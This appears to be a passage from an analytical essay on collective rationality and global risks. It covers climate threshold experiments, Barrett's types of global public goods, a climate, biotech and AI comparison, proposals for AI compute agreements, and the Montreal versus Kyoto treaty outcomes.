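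List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that gives every voter equal weight and treats every question alike can guarantee consistent answers for every combination of consistent views the voters might hold. If each minister were equally likely to hold any of the four consistent sets of views, the contradiction would appear in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9%. Real ministers talk before they vote, which may bring their views closer together.

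### Paying to avert a disaster

Coordination is easier to study in a laboratory. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on whether people will pay enough into a common fund when all of them suffer if it falls short. In each group, six players started with €40 each and could pay in €0, €2 or €4 per round for ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. Otherwise, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing the money they had left, depending on the version of the experiment.

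A fair share was €20. At a risk of 90%, paying is clearly worthwhile, because each player keeps €20 for certain if everyone pays, but only €4 on average if nobody does. If the other five have each promised a fair share, the sixth gains nothing by holding back, because the fund would then miss its target. The game therefore has a good equilibrium as well as a bad one, and the players only had to find the good one. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated this version, only about half of the original groups did. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups that failed missed the target by a small margin, so their members had paid nearly enough and still stood to lose the rest of their money.

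Groups did worse at lower risks, but that reflects less badly on them. At a 50% risk, members of a group that pays nothing keep €20 each on average, the same as in a group that pays. At a 10% risk they keep €36, so reaching the target would have left them with less money on average.

These players knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied what happens when people don't know. They pointed out that climate negotiations usually resemble the helmet problem, since every country gains by continuing to emit. Fear of crossing a known threshold can change this, because a country that fails to cut its emissions may bring disaster on itself. In their experiment, groups that knew the threshold nearly always stayed on the safe side of it, even if they were unsure how bad the disaster would be. Among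 groups that did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed.

The effect was sharp in a follow-up experiment by the same researchers, whose design Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Groups of ten played a single round after telling each other what they intended to do. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player, but if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. When groups knew the threshold was 150 chips, 80% avoided the loss, but none did when they knew only that it lay somewhere between 100 and 200.

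Suppose a player is deciding whether to buy one more €1 chip. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100, the chip reduces the risk of disaster by about one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to her, and with the €0.05 payment she gets back €0.20 for her euro. But the other nine players also get €0.20 each, so the chip is worth €2 to the group, twice what it costs. The helmet problem involves the same conflict between individual and group interests. If the range is only 145 to 155, the same chip reduces the risk by about ten points, and she gains roughly €1.50 herself.

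Buying the chip becomes profitable at some point as the range of possible thresholds narrows from 140–160 to 145–155. At 140–160, the chip is worth only about €0.80 to the buyer. No group avoided disaster at that range, while 40% of groups did at 145–155. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* lists other experiments in which people who did not know the threshold contributed too little or took too much from a shared resource.

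Hurlstone and colleagues returned to the ten-round game, in which players can see what the others have paid. They recruited 240 people from an Australian university, gave each $40 and put them in groups of six. If a group missed the target, its players lost 90% of their remaining money. With a known target of $120, 90% of the groups paid enough. When the target could be anything up to $240, only 30% paid $120 or more. In some groups, the researchers announced halfway through that the target lay between $108 and $132, and 70% of those groups reached $120. With ten groups in each version, the improvement from 30% to 70% could be due to chance. A vaguer warning, of a target between $84 and $156, made little difference.

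The comparison makes the uncertain groups look worse than they were. The researchers calculated that a perfectly coordinated group facing the full uncertainty should have paid about $107, because beyond that point the extra safety is worth less than it costs. Purely self-interested players would have paid about $11 between them. The groups paid $101 on average, so although they usually fell short of $120, they came close to what was best for them jointly. Barrett and Dannenberg's players did much worse, perhaps because they had only one round and could not watch each other pay.

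### From six players to two hundred states

These games are much simpler than treaty negotiations. In the basic version, everyone starts with the same amount, and whoever refuses to pay shares the loss. Players have no reason to doubt the danger, because the experimenter has explained the rules. Governments, by contrast, argue about whether a danger is real, some countries have much more to lose than others, and the minister who saves money now may have left office when the disaster arrives.

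In some experiments, groups did better when players could communicate. Hurlstone and colleagues describe one in which, for the first three rounds, a computer made three players pay the maximum and the other three pay nothing. When the players took over, the three who had kept their money still paid much less than the rest. Groups were far more likely to succeed if players could announce what they intended to pay, because the richer ones could then promise to make up the difference. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication helped, even in culturally mixed groups, although committed free riders ignored it.

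Other experiments add politics. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided 18 players into six "countries" of three. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, let players elect representatives and vote them out after each game. Voters favoured representatives who paid little and so pushed the others into paying more. This strategy may benefit an individual country, and the group can still reach its target, but it is risky if several countries try it at once.

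The experiments are useful mainly because researchers can change one feature of the problem and keep the rest the same. They give good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold makes cooperation harder, but we can't use them to estimate how likely governments are to fail. Governments have treaties, trade sanctions and side payments, which these players lacked, but they also have to persuade parliaments and voters.

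### Who is "we"?

Collective rationality assumes that the members of a group have interests in common. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who have both researched catastrophic risk, doubt that this holds for humanity as a whole. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that "we" will have time to think once we have steered humanity to safety, and *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) asks who "we" is. The paper criticises research on existential risk in general and does not discuss civilisational adequacy by name, but the objection applies to it. Civilisation makes no decisions, and the people in it disagree about which risks are worth taking. Someone who hopes that technology will overcome the limits of the human body will see slower progress as a danger, while others see faster progress as one.

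They also argue that some people create far more risk than others. They call the main creators of risk "Agents of Doom" and name military-industrial complexes, enormous technology firms and powerful states. In their view, the best-known books on existential risk treat dangerous technologies as arriving more or less by themselves, and rarely examine who is driving them. Cremer and Kemp (2024), the book version of the paper, adds that the field is aligned with the interests of elites who contribute to the risk. Kemp is blunter in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, where he blames a very small number of secretive and wealthy groups for nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. If he is right, saying that civilisation is failing spreads the blame over billions of people who had no say and hides who profited.

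One reply is that a group's institutions can work badly even if the group isn't an agent. Nobody decided that hockey players as a group should play without helmets, yet the result was bad for nearly all of them. Yudkowsky's approach can also accommodate Cremer and Kemp's point, since his first cause of failure concerns who makes the decisions and who benefits.

A better reply is that even if a few companies and governments create most of the danger, we still have to explain why the very large group of people with an interest in stopping them hasn't done so. That is again a question about collective rationality. Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to deliberate about which risks to accept, for example in citizens' assemblies. That may well be a good idea, but those citizens would first have to organise and get powerful people to listen.

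The objection does affect which remedies could work. Hockey players all lose by going bareheaded, so they will vote for a rule requiring helmets. A company that makes billions from a dangerous product, and expects other people to bear most of the harm, will lobby against a rule restricting it, and somebody will have to overrule the company. Many risks combine the two situations. An AI developer might sincerely prefer a slower race and still stand to make a fortune by winning a fast one. Oil companies profit from fossil fuels, but billions of people also benefit from heating their homes with them, and many of those people would have to vote for any rule limiting their use.

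## What makes a global risk hard to solve

Some global problems are inherently harder than others, so we can't judge a government's competence by its successes and failures without considering how hard the problems were. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett wrote that the greatest successes so far, including the eradication of smallpox and the protection of the ozone layer, "were relatively easy", and that many of the remaining problems will be harder.

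### Five kinds of global public good

Global public goods benefit every country, whether or not it helped pay for them. There is no world government to tax countries for them, so each country decides what to contribute. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts these goods by whose effort determines the outcome.

Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, meaning that one country with suitable rockets can do it for everybody, even if the others won't help. Barrett expects a country to provide such a good if it would gain more than the whole job costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deflection costs $20 billion and would spare the United States an expected loss of $100 billion. The United States would then pay even if nobody else did. If no country stood to gain more than $15 billion, several would have to share the cost, as governments do for CERN, the European particle physics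 laboratory. This works badly when the people who need the good are poor. An American charity paid for the research behind the polio vaccines, and the rest of the world got to use them, but diseases that occur only in poor countries have attracted much less research.

Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because one country that still had the disease could have reinfected the others. Every government therefore had to do its part, including those with the least money and the least control over their territory. The incentives were unusually favourable. Countries could stop vaccinating once the disease was gone, so even the last infected country had a strong reason to finish the job. By the estimates Barrett cites, outside donors spent about $100 million on eradication over ten years, and it saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. That is a return of 459 to 1 if later savings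 are discounted at 3% a year. Yet the campaign nearly failed. Countries gave little beyond what the World Health Organization's rules obliged them to pay, and the task force's preface suggests that success may have depended on a pause in Sudan's civil war. Coming so close to failure with such favourable incentives reflects worse on the institutions involved than failing at a harder task would have.

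Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is an aggregate effort, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. No small country can spoil the result. In his review of *Why Cooperate?*, Jonathan Anomaly (2009) gives Monaco and Montenegro as examples. But the large emitters all have to do more than is in their own interest. Suppose that avoiding a tonne is worth $100 to the world, of which one country receives $10. Acting in its own interest, that country will make only the cuts that cost it less than $10 a tonne. These cuts also raise its factories' costs, so some production may move to countries with looser rules, partly offsetting the cuts.

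Restraint with weapons costs little, since countries only have to refrain from building or using something. The difficulty is that the rule has to restrain whichever capable country is most tempted to break it. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) reports Barrett's main example of success, which is that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nuclear powers have fought opponents without nuclear weapons in that time, and could sometimes have gained a military advantage by using theirs. But a taboo developed against using them, so a government that did would have severely damaged its reputation.

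Agreeing on technical standards is the easiest kind of global problem to solve, because countries want to do what the others do. Pilots on international flights must speak either English or the language of the country they are flying to, and air traffic controllers must speak both, so they always have a language in common. No airline gains by breaking this rule. Gibraltar switched to driving on the right in 1929 without a treaty, because its drivers kept colliding with traffic to and from Spain. A reluctant country will usually adopt a standard once enough others have, because being different is inconvenient.

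A real risk often combines these kinds of problem. Katja Grace imagines a future in which governments lead the development of AI. Working out how to control a superintelligence is then a single best effort, because one country's discovery could serve everyone. Stopping countries from racing or keeping the benefits for themselves requires mutual restraint. This seems right, but a method of control protects people only if developers use it. If a single uncontrolled system could do irreversible harm, getting every developer to adopt the method is a weakest-link problem too. Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem, since a pathogen released in one country endangers all the others. He expects countries to spend too little on prevention, which mostly helps foreigners, and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

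Barrett's scheme also assumes that people agree about what is good for them. When Barrett described a worldwide ban on genetic enhancement as a global public good, Anomaly objected that it is unclear how many people want one. Nobody wants an asteroid to hit the Earth, but plenty of people want AI to arrive sooner, and they would not regard a slowdown as a benefit that others are failing to help provide.

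### Which problems do governments solve?

*Addressing Global Environmental Externalities* (Libecap 2013), a study on Muehlhauser's reading list, compares five cross-border environmental problems to explain why countries deal with some and neglect others. By Libecap's account, governments had generally succeeded in creating national parks that the whole world values, restricting trade in endangered species, and phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They had not managed to limit greenhouse gas emissions or catches of fish that migrate across oceans.

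Libecap argues that some global risks are harder to solve because agreements on them are harder to reach and enforce. Agreement is less likely when scientists are unsure how large the harm is or what preventing it would cost. It is also less likely when countries want different things, when one side has information that the others can't check, and when governments expect others to cheat or newcomers to enter. Newcomers are a serious problem in ocean fishing, because a shipowner can register a boat under the flag of a country that accepts fewer restrictions.

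He uses American oil fields to show how hard bargaining can be. Several firms often hold leases above the same underground reservoir, so each has an incentive to pump quickly before its neighbours drain the oil. In 1926 a federal board estimated that firms were recovering 20–25% of the oil, when more restrained pumping could have recovered almost 90%. The obvious remedy is to let one firm run the whole field and divide the proceeds. In seven fields in Texas and New Mexico, agreeing on the shares took between four and nine years, even though the firms were all in one country, under one legal system, and wanted the same thing. In one field they voted at least 58 times. The firms could not be sure what each lease was worth, so each had room to argue for a larger share.

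Barrett thinks differences between countries often help, because a country with a lot to gain can pay others to take part. Libecap accepts that such payments can work, but emphasises that countries first have to agree on who pays, how much and for how long, and that negotiating this uses up some of the gain.

Better science can make agreement harder or easier. In some of the models Libecap reviews, countries cooperate while they are equally ignorant about who will benefit, and stop when they find out. In the threshold experiments, however, groups did better when they knew more. This is probably because the players all started with the same money and faced the same loss, so learning where the threshold lay did not reveal that some would be better off without an agreement.

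Libecap presented his explanation as hypotheses for other researchers to test, and his five cases cannot confirm it because he already knew their outcomes. All five are also environmental. A country that broke an agreement on AI might gain a military lead over its rivals, which a country doesn't get by overfishing tuna.

### Climate change, synthetic biology and AI compared

Seven features make a global risk harder to deal with, and climate change, synthetic biology and advanced AI have them to different degrees. Synthetic biology, the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones, is a catastrophic risk mainly because someone could make a dangerous pathogen and release it, deliberately or by accident.

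| Feature | Climate change | Synthetic biology | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few tries** | No | Only for the worst pathogens | Disputed |
| **Irreversible failure** | Partly | In the worst case | Yes, if people lose control |
| **No clear warning** | Trend clear, thresholds unclear | Often none before an attack | Disputed |
| **Costs now, benefits later** | Very much so | Somewhat | Less so, if AI comes soon |
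| **Advantage to whoever defects** | Moderate | Small for most governments | Very large |
| **Many actors able to cause the harm** | Many contribute, few matter alone | Many, probably increasing | Few now, perhaps more later |
| **Unsolved technical core** | Mostly no | Partly | Yes |

A problem is harder if it allows only a few attempts. Governments can revise their climate policies every year and copy whatever has worked elsewhere. Health agencies get regular practice on natural outbreaks, but they may get none on a pathogen designed to be worse. In a post for MIRI, Muehlhauser gave three reasons for thinking AI especially hard: few chances, novel control problems and arms races. He expected few chances partly because rivals would be in a hurry. Someone who thinks AI will improve gradually would expect developers to get plenty of practice by learning from the failures of many weaker systems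 first.

Some greenhouse gases go on warming the planet for several hundred years, and seas can rise for thousands (Jagers, Harring and colleagues, 2019, *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*). But climate damage grows with the amount of warming, so a world that misses a target of 2 degrees still has good reason to stop at 2.5. Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen after its release, although most epidemics end and leave survivors who can prepare for the next one. Losing control of an AI more capable than people could be worse, because the system might prevent anyone from correcting the mistake. People who doubt that an AI could resist being switched off will think this failure much easier to reverse.

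Warning matters because a known danger is easier to agree about. Even then, treaties typically fail unless the benefits of avoiding the catastrophe are high compared with the costs (Barrett, 2013). The trend in global temperature is clear, but the thresholds are uncertain. One estimate cited by Hurlstone and colleagues puts the limit for preserving the large polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Natural epidemics warn people about pandemics in general, but a terrorist who had made a new virus would probably give no warning. Researchers can observe today's AI systems misbehaving, but they disagree about whether a more capable system would fail in similar ways or behave well until it was too late to stop.

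Timing is a bigger obstacle to action on climate change than on pandemics or AI. *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta* (Maggi and Staiger, 2022) models climate change as a harm that countries do to each other and that people alive now do to later generations, who have no say in the negotiations. Pandemic preparation looks wasted in most years, but the taxpayers who fund it could need it at any time. Slowing AI would mean giving up income, and perhaps new medicines, straight away. But if advanced AI is only a few years off, the people who gave these up would also avoid the danger. That should make leaders more willing to act than they are on climate change, whose worst effects most of them will not live to see.

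A country that keeps burning coal while others stop gets cheaper energy and suffers only part of the climate damage. Few governments would gain by releasing a contagious pathogen, since it would probably infect their own people. Terrorists may not care about infecting their own people, and an ambitious scientist can win attention with a risky experiment, but neither gains anything as valuable as control of a world-changing technology. If Muehlhauser was right that advanced AI would give its makers such an advantage, AI developers will be much more tempted to defect than hockey players are to take off their helmets.

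The number of actors matters for two reasons. Jagers and colleagues point out that coordination gets harder as more people are involved, and that large groups have to negotiate through representatives, who may put their own interests first. Climate change is an extreme case because billions of people emit, though hardly any of them could cause much warming alone. With an engineered pathogen, one careless or malicious group might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so each additional group with the necessary skills adds to the risk. Only a few organisations can now afford to train the most capable AI systems, though Muehlhauser expected smaller teams to catch up.

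Climate change also has the clearest technical solution. The United Nations report that prompted David Victor's gloomy remark found that countries could still keep warming within two degrees by using available technologies and making international agreements. Biologists know how to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but they can't yet prepare a vaccine against a virus that nobody has seen. No one has shown how to control an AI that is more capable than its makers. Muehlhauser thought this might require advances in philosophy, which engineers didn't need to build a safe autopilot. Engineers who expect today's safety methods to keep working as AI systems improve will consider the technical problem at least half solved.

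Counting how many of these features each risk has would be misleading, because any one of them can be decisive. For example, a problem is unsolvable if nobody knows how to solve it, whatever its other advantages. But the comparison does show where opinions about AI make the most difference. Pessimists think developers will get few chances, little warning and no opportunity to undo a mistake. If developers instead get many chances and can correct their errors, as optimists expect, AI may be easier to handle than climate change in several respects.

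### Could AI be easier to restrain?

Malo Bourgon, who now runs MIRI, shares Muehlhauser's fear of advanced AI but argues that countries could agree to hold it back. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he agrees with his host that a fairly small number of companies make the necessary chips. Governments could therefore track the chips and eventually have manufacturers build in devices that report where each chip is and what it is doing. Until then, inspectors could visit data centres, much as they visit nuclear sites. Carbon dioxide and viruses are harder to track, because people burn fossil fuels in almost every country and viruses can copy themselves.

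This advantage may not last. It depends on dangerous systems needing very large numbers of specialised chips, and a way of training them with fewer chips would weaken it. Bourgon also wants governments to prevent anyone they have not approved from getting enough computing power to train such systems, which would be hard even with few manufacturers. He does not think the political will exists yet, and he doubts there are ten or twenty years to build it.

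But he thinks an agreement can work without catching every offender. He estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to make heritable genetic changes to human embryos. Scientists agreed not to do it, and the few who have broken the taboo have lost their funding and their colleagues' respect. The example is encouraging, but most scientists give up little by obeying the taboo, and a single violation harms few people. An AI company would have to give up far more, and a single violation might cause a catastrophe.

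Bourgon's other argument is that leaders would share in the disaster, so "nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose control." He says that Ronald Reagan was depressed for two weeks after watching *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack on the United States, and credits the film with helping to persuade Reagan to negotiate with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. One film is a weak explanation for a change in superpower relations, but the general point is sound. A president who believed he would probably die in a catastrophe, whichever country caused it, would have little interest in causing it first.

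How much this helps depends on how dangerous leaders believe AI to be. Suppose two countries can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 60. If either races, there is some chance of a disaster in which each loses 500. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 100 and the other gets nothing. When both race, they are equally likely to win.

If the chance of disaster is 2%, a country that races while the other holds back can expect 98 minus 10, or 88, which is more than the 60 it would get by also holding back. If the other country races, racing is still better, with an expected gain of 39 instead of a loss of 10. Both countries therefore race and expect 39 each, although they could have had 60 each by holding back. This is the helmet problem, and only an agreement with real penalties would solve it.

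If the chance of disaster is 20%, a country that races alone can expect to gain 80 and lose 100, a net loss of 20, so it would rather hold back as long as the other does. With these invented figures, two countries that are both holding back have no reason to start racing if the risk is above about 7%. But if either believes that the other is already racing, it will race too, because it expects to lose 60 by racing and 100 by holding back. Each would therefore need to see that the other had stopped, and chips that inspectors can count would make that easier to check.

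## Climate change compared with the ozone layer

If difficulty matters as much as it seems to, the same institutions should succeed with an easier problem and fail with a harder one. Ozone depletion and climate change come close to a fair test of this. Both result from long-lived gases that many countries release, and no country can stop either alone. Much the same governments negotiated over both in the same decades. They have nearly eliminated the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, but greenhouse gas emissions are near their record high.

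### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in fridges and spray cans, drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the American law professor Cass Sunstein (2008) compares the responses to this discovery and to global warming.

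DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, at first dismissed the hypothesis as speculation. American shoppers took it more seriously and soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans. The ban cost little because people could easily do without CFC sprays.

European governments refused to follow. CFC exports earned Britain foreign currency, and its government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), another large producer. Negotiations made no progress for about a decade. By 1982 some American delegates were saying they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

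In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. This "hole" alarmed the public, and a large scientific review the next year concluded that growing CFC use would cause heavy ozone losses. DuPont, which had made progress on substitutes, then supported an international limit. President Reagan's officials argued about whether to go further until his economic advisers reported that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. At Montreal in September 1987, the Americans wanted a 95% cut and the Europeans wanted a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

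Every country has now ratified the Montreal Protocol. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency (WMO), gives the dates by which scientists in a 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to 1980 levels: about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next edition of that assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is the place to check for current dates. Its executive summary is out, and the full report is due on 31 December.

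The ozone layer's recovery is slow and uneven. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that unusual winds enlarged the hole that year, and that researchers now expect it to recover by the 2070s. A senior scientist estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much of the damaging chemicals as it did in 2000. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that emissions from industry are now slowing the recovery.

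### What each treaty was worth to the United States

Governments tried a similar approach to the climate at Kyoto in 1997. Wealthy and formerly communist countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. The American target was a 7% cut, while China, India and other developing countries accepted no limits. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries from limits, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

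Sunstein attributes the difference to what each treaty appeared to offer the United States. His figures for Montreal come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and those for Kyoto come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The figures are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
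| **Montreal, all countries comply** | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| **Montreal, US complies alone** | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| **Kyoto, all parties comply** | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| **Kyoto, US complies alone** | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these numbers, Americans would get back about $170 for every dollar they spent on the Montreal Protocol and about four cents for every dollar on the Kyoto Protocol. The United States gained by protecting the ozone layer whatever other countries did, so it did not face a hockey-helmet problem.

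The United States still needed other countries to act eventually. Without controls, EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7% by 2050 and 50% by 2100. If the United States acted alone, the losses would be 10.4% and 49%, because other countries' use of the chemicals was growing. With the treaty, they would be 1.9% and 1.2%. Acting alone would therefore have helped for a few decades, which made it worthwhile, but it would not have saved the ozone layer.

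Sunstein made two small mistakes with these figures, neither of which affects his conclusion. He writes that Kyoto would have cost the United States $313 billion more than Montreal, but the difference in his tables is $304 billion. He also compares dollars from different years without adjusting for inflation, although American prices rose by about a fifth between 1985 and 1990.

A more serious problem is that his estimates of Montreal's benefits are inconsistent. His rough estimate for the whole world, which builds on a Canadian study, is $1,131 billion, less than a third of EPA's figure for the United States alone. The world estimate stops in 2060 and includes about 330,000 prevented deaths from skin cancer, while EPA's runs to 2165 and includes about five million among Americans. Most of those Americans had not been born in 1987, so the total depends heavily on how much weight one gives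 to the distant future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, $100 of benefit a century from now is worth $37 today, and at 3% it is worth $5.

The 170-to-1 return is therefore not reliable, but Montreal was almost certainly a good deal. Even if the United States received only a tenth of the lower world estimate, it would gain about five times what it expected to pay. Kyoto would still have been a bad deal under Nordhaus and Boyer's lowest cost estimate, $91 billion if countries could trade emission permits worldwide. Kyoto's benefits are less certain, and Sunstein accepts that they could be much larger with a lower discount rate or a greater risk of abrupt warming. He says he is describing what American decision-makers believed, without endorsing the numbers.

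Climate action can be worthwhile even though Kyoto was a bad deal. Sunstein himself thought that a well-designed agreement would benefit the world. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated the total damage from climate change at about $4 trillion and Kyoto's benefit to the world at $96 billion, about 2% of that. They expected the treaty to lower temperatures in 2100 by only 0.03°C, partly because the fastest-growing emitters had no targets. It is hard to call the Senate incompetent for rejecting an expensive treaty that would have achieved so little, and the failure of governments to produce a better one is more worrying.

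### Substitutes, producers and trade

American self-interest doesn't explain why the other countries joined. Some had much less to gain, particularly since the skin cancer risk falls mainly on light-skinned people. The treaty let developing countries increase their use of the chemicals for ten years before cutting it, and richer countries set up a fund, initially worth $400 million, to help them.

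The Montreal Protocol also threatened trade sanctions against countries that did not comply. Once most of the world's customers were in member countries, a country that kept making CFCs would have had few places to sell them. DuPont wanted wide membership because it feared that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. Kyoto had no such penalties. Sunstein notes that Barrett gives enforcement and the relocation of industry more weight than he does. Barrett's emphasis seems right for the reluctant countries, though American self-interest got the treaty started.

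The most important difference may be that the companies that made CFCs could also make the substitutes. There were only a few large producers, their CFC business was not especially profitable, and a ban would create a market for the new chemicals. ICI, which had helped turn Britain against controls, later saw the same opportunity. The phase-out cost less than the EPA had predicted.

Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, vehicles, steelworks and homes, and most of their owners do not sell the alternatives. Daniel Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied to Sunstein that the comparison understated how many more activities cause climate change and how much broader the measures against it have to be. This is a fair criticism of relying on one figure for costs and one for benefits. If two treaties had the same total cost, one that required changes from a dozen companies would be much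 easier to carry out than one that required them from a billion households.

Trade measures are also more contentious when nearly every product involves some carbon. Like Montreal's sanctions, the European Union's charge on carbon-intensive imports reduces the advantage of producing in a country with looser rules. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that many developing countries complained about such charges at that year's UN climate conference.

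### The climate record since 1990

According to Sunstein, emissions from the countries with Kyoto targets, including the United States, fell by 5.9% between 1990 and 2003, but most of the reductions came from former communist countries, whose economies had collapsed. Emissions rose by 24% in Canada, which ratified Kyoto, and by 13% in the United States, which did not. Sunstein expected most European countries to miss their targets, but the 15 countries that then made up the European Union met their joint target, with some help from the recession that began in 2008. Emissions growth elsewhere far outweighed their cuts.

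World greenhouse gas emissions are now roughly 50% higher than in 1990. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual Emissions Gap Report, which compares what countries are doing with what their goals require. The latest edition puts 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). That is about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a difference within measurement error. Fossil fuel emissions rose slightly, but wildfires released less.

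The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, and UNEP expects warming to reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies. It expects 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges and keep making similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their more distant net-zero targets. To limit peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their pledges for that period add up to a cut of 11–15%.

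The latest climate conference, COP31, did little to close the gap. It met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 and ran longer than any before it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The Turkish and Australian hosts proposed an overall political agreement that did not clearly call for reducing fossil fuels. The European Union, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours.

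Observers disagree about who was responsible. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. They say many developing countries would have accepted the agreement despite its weaknesses. Greenpeace's head of delegation, quoted in the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), said that campaigners had stopped a bad deal but that leaving without any deal was still a failure.

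The collapse probably matters less than the emissions figures, since the agreement would have been mainly a statement of intent. Countries did agree on 36 items of a more technical kind, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* (2026). Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries adopted a goal of meeting 35% of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035. But the conference works by consensus, so a small group of countries can block any decision that threatens their main source of income.

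### Were the necessary actions too heroic?

MIRI quotes David Victor's remark, from the radio programme *Radiolab*, that keeping warming to two degrees would take "heroic" actions. Victor was expressing more doubt about governments than about technology.

So far he looks right. Even UNEP's most optimistic projection is slightly above two degrees, and it assumes governments will keep long-term promises that their present policies do not match. The United States, the second-largest emitter, has left the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own climate pledges. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that the American government has also ordered coal-fired power stations to stay open longer and ended tax credits for wind and solar projects.

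But the outlook has improved since he spoke. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP's projections were above 3°C. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* lowered the projection under current policies to 2.8°C, from 3.1°C the year before, though 0.1°C of the drop came from a change of method. It also lowered the projection under pledges to 2.3–2.5°C. The projection under pledges has since gone back up to 2.6°C, which NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) attributes to the American withdrawal and to higher estimates of past emissions.

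Cheaper technology accounts for much of the improvement. Solar panels and lithium-ion battery packs now cost roughly a tenth of what they did in 2010. Since the Paris Agreement, solar capacity has grown seven times faster than forecasters expected, and renewable capacity as a whole three times faster. Today a government may replace a coal-fired power station with solar panels and batteries just because they are cheaper. In 2014 the same decision would have required much more of the heroism that Victor thought was missing.

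### Competence and the price of acting

The contrast may mean that institutions are competent only when action benefits the countries and companies that matter most. Britain obstructed the ozone negotiations but later became a leader on climate change, where its Kyoto target was easier than it looked because its emissions had already fallen by 5% since 1990. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions were already 30% below that. It is hard to explain a reversal like Britain's by saying that some governments are wise and others foolish.

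Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs under the Montreal Protocol turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to phase these down too. Carbon News reports that 164 parties have ratified the amendment, which should prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The governments that could not agree on fossil fuels at Antalya can therefore cooperate on greenhouse gases when a few industries produce them and substitutes exist.

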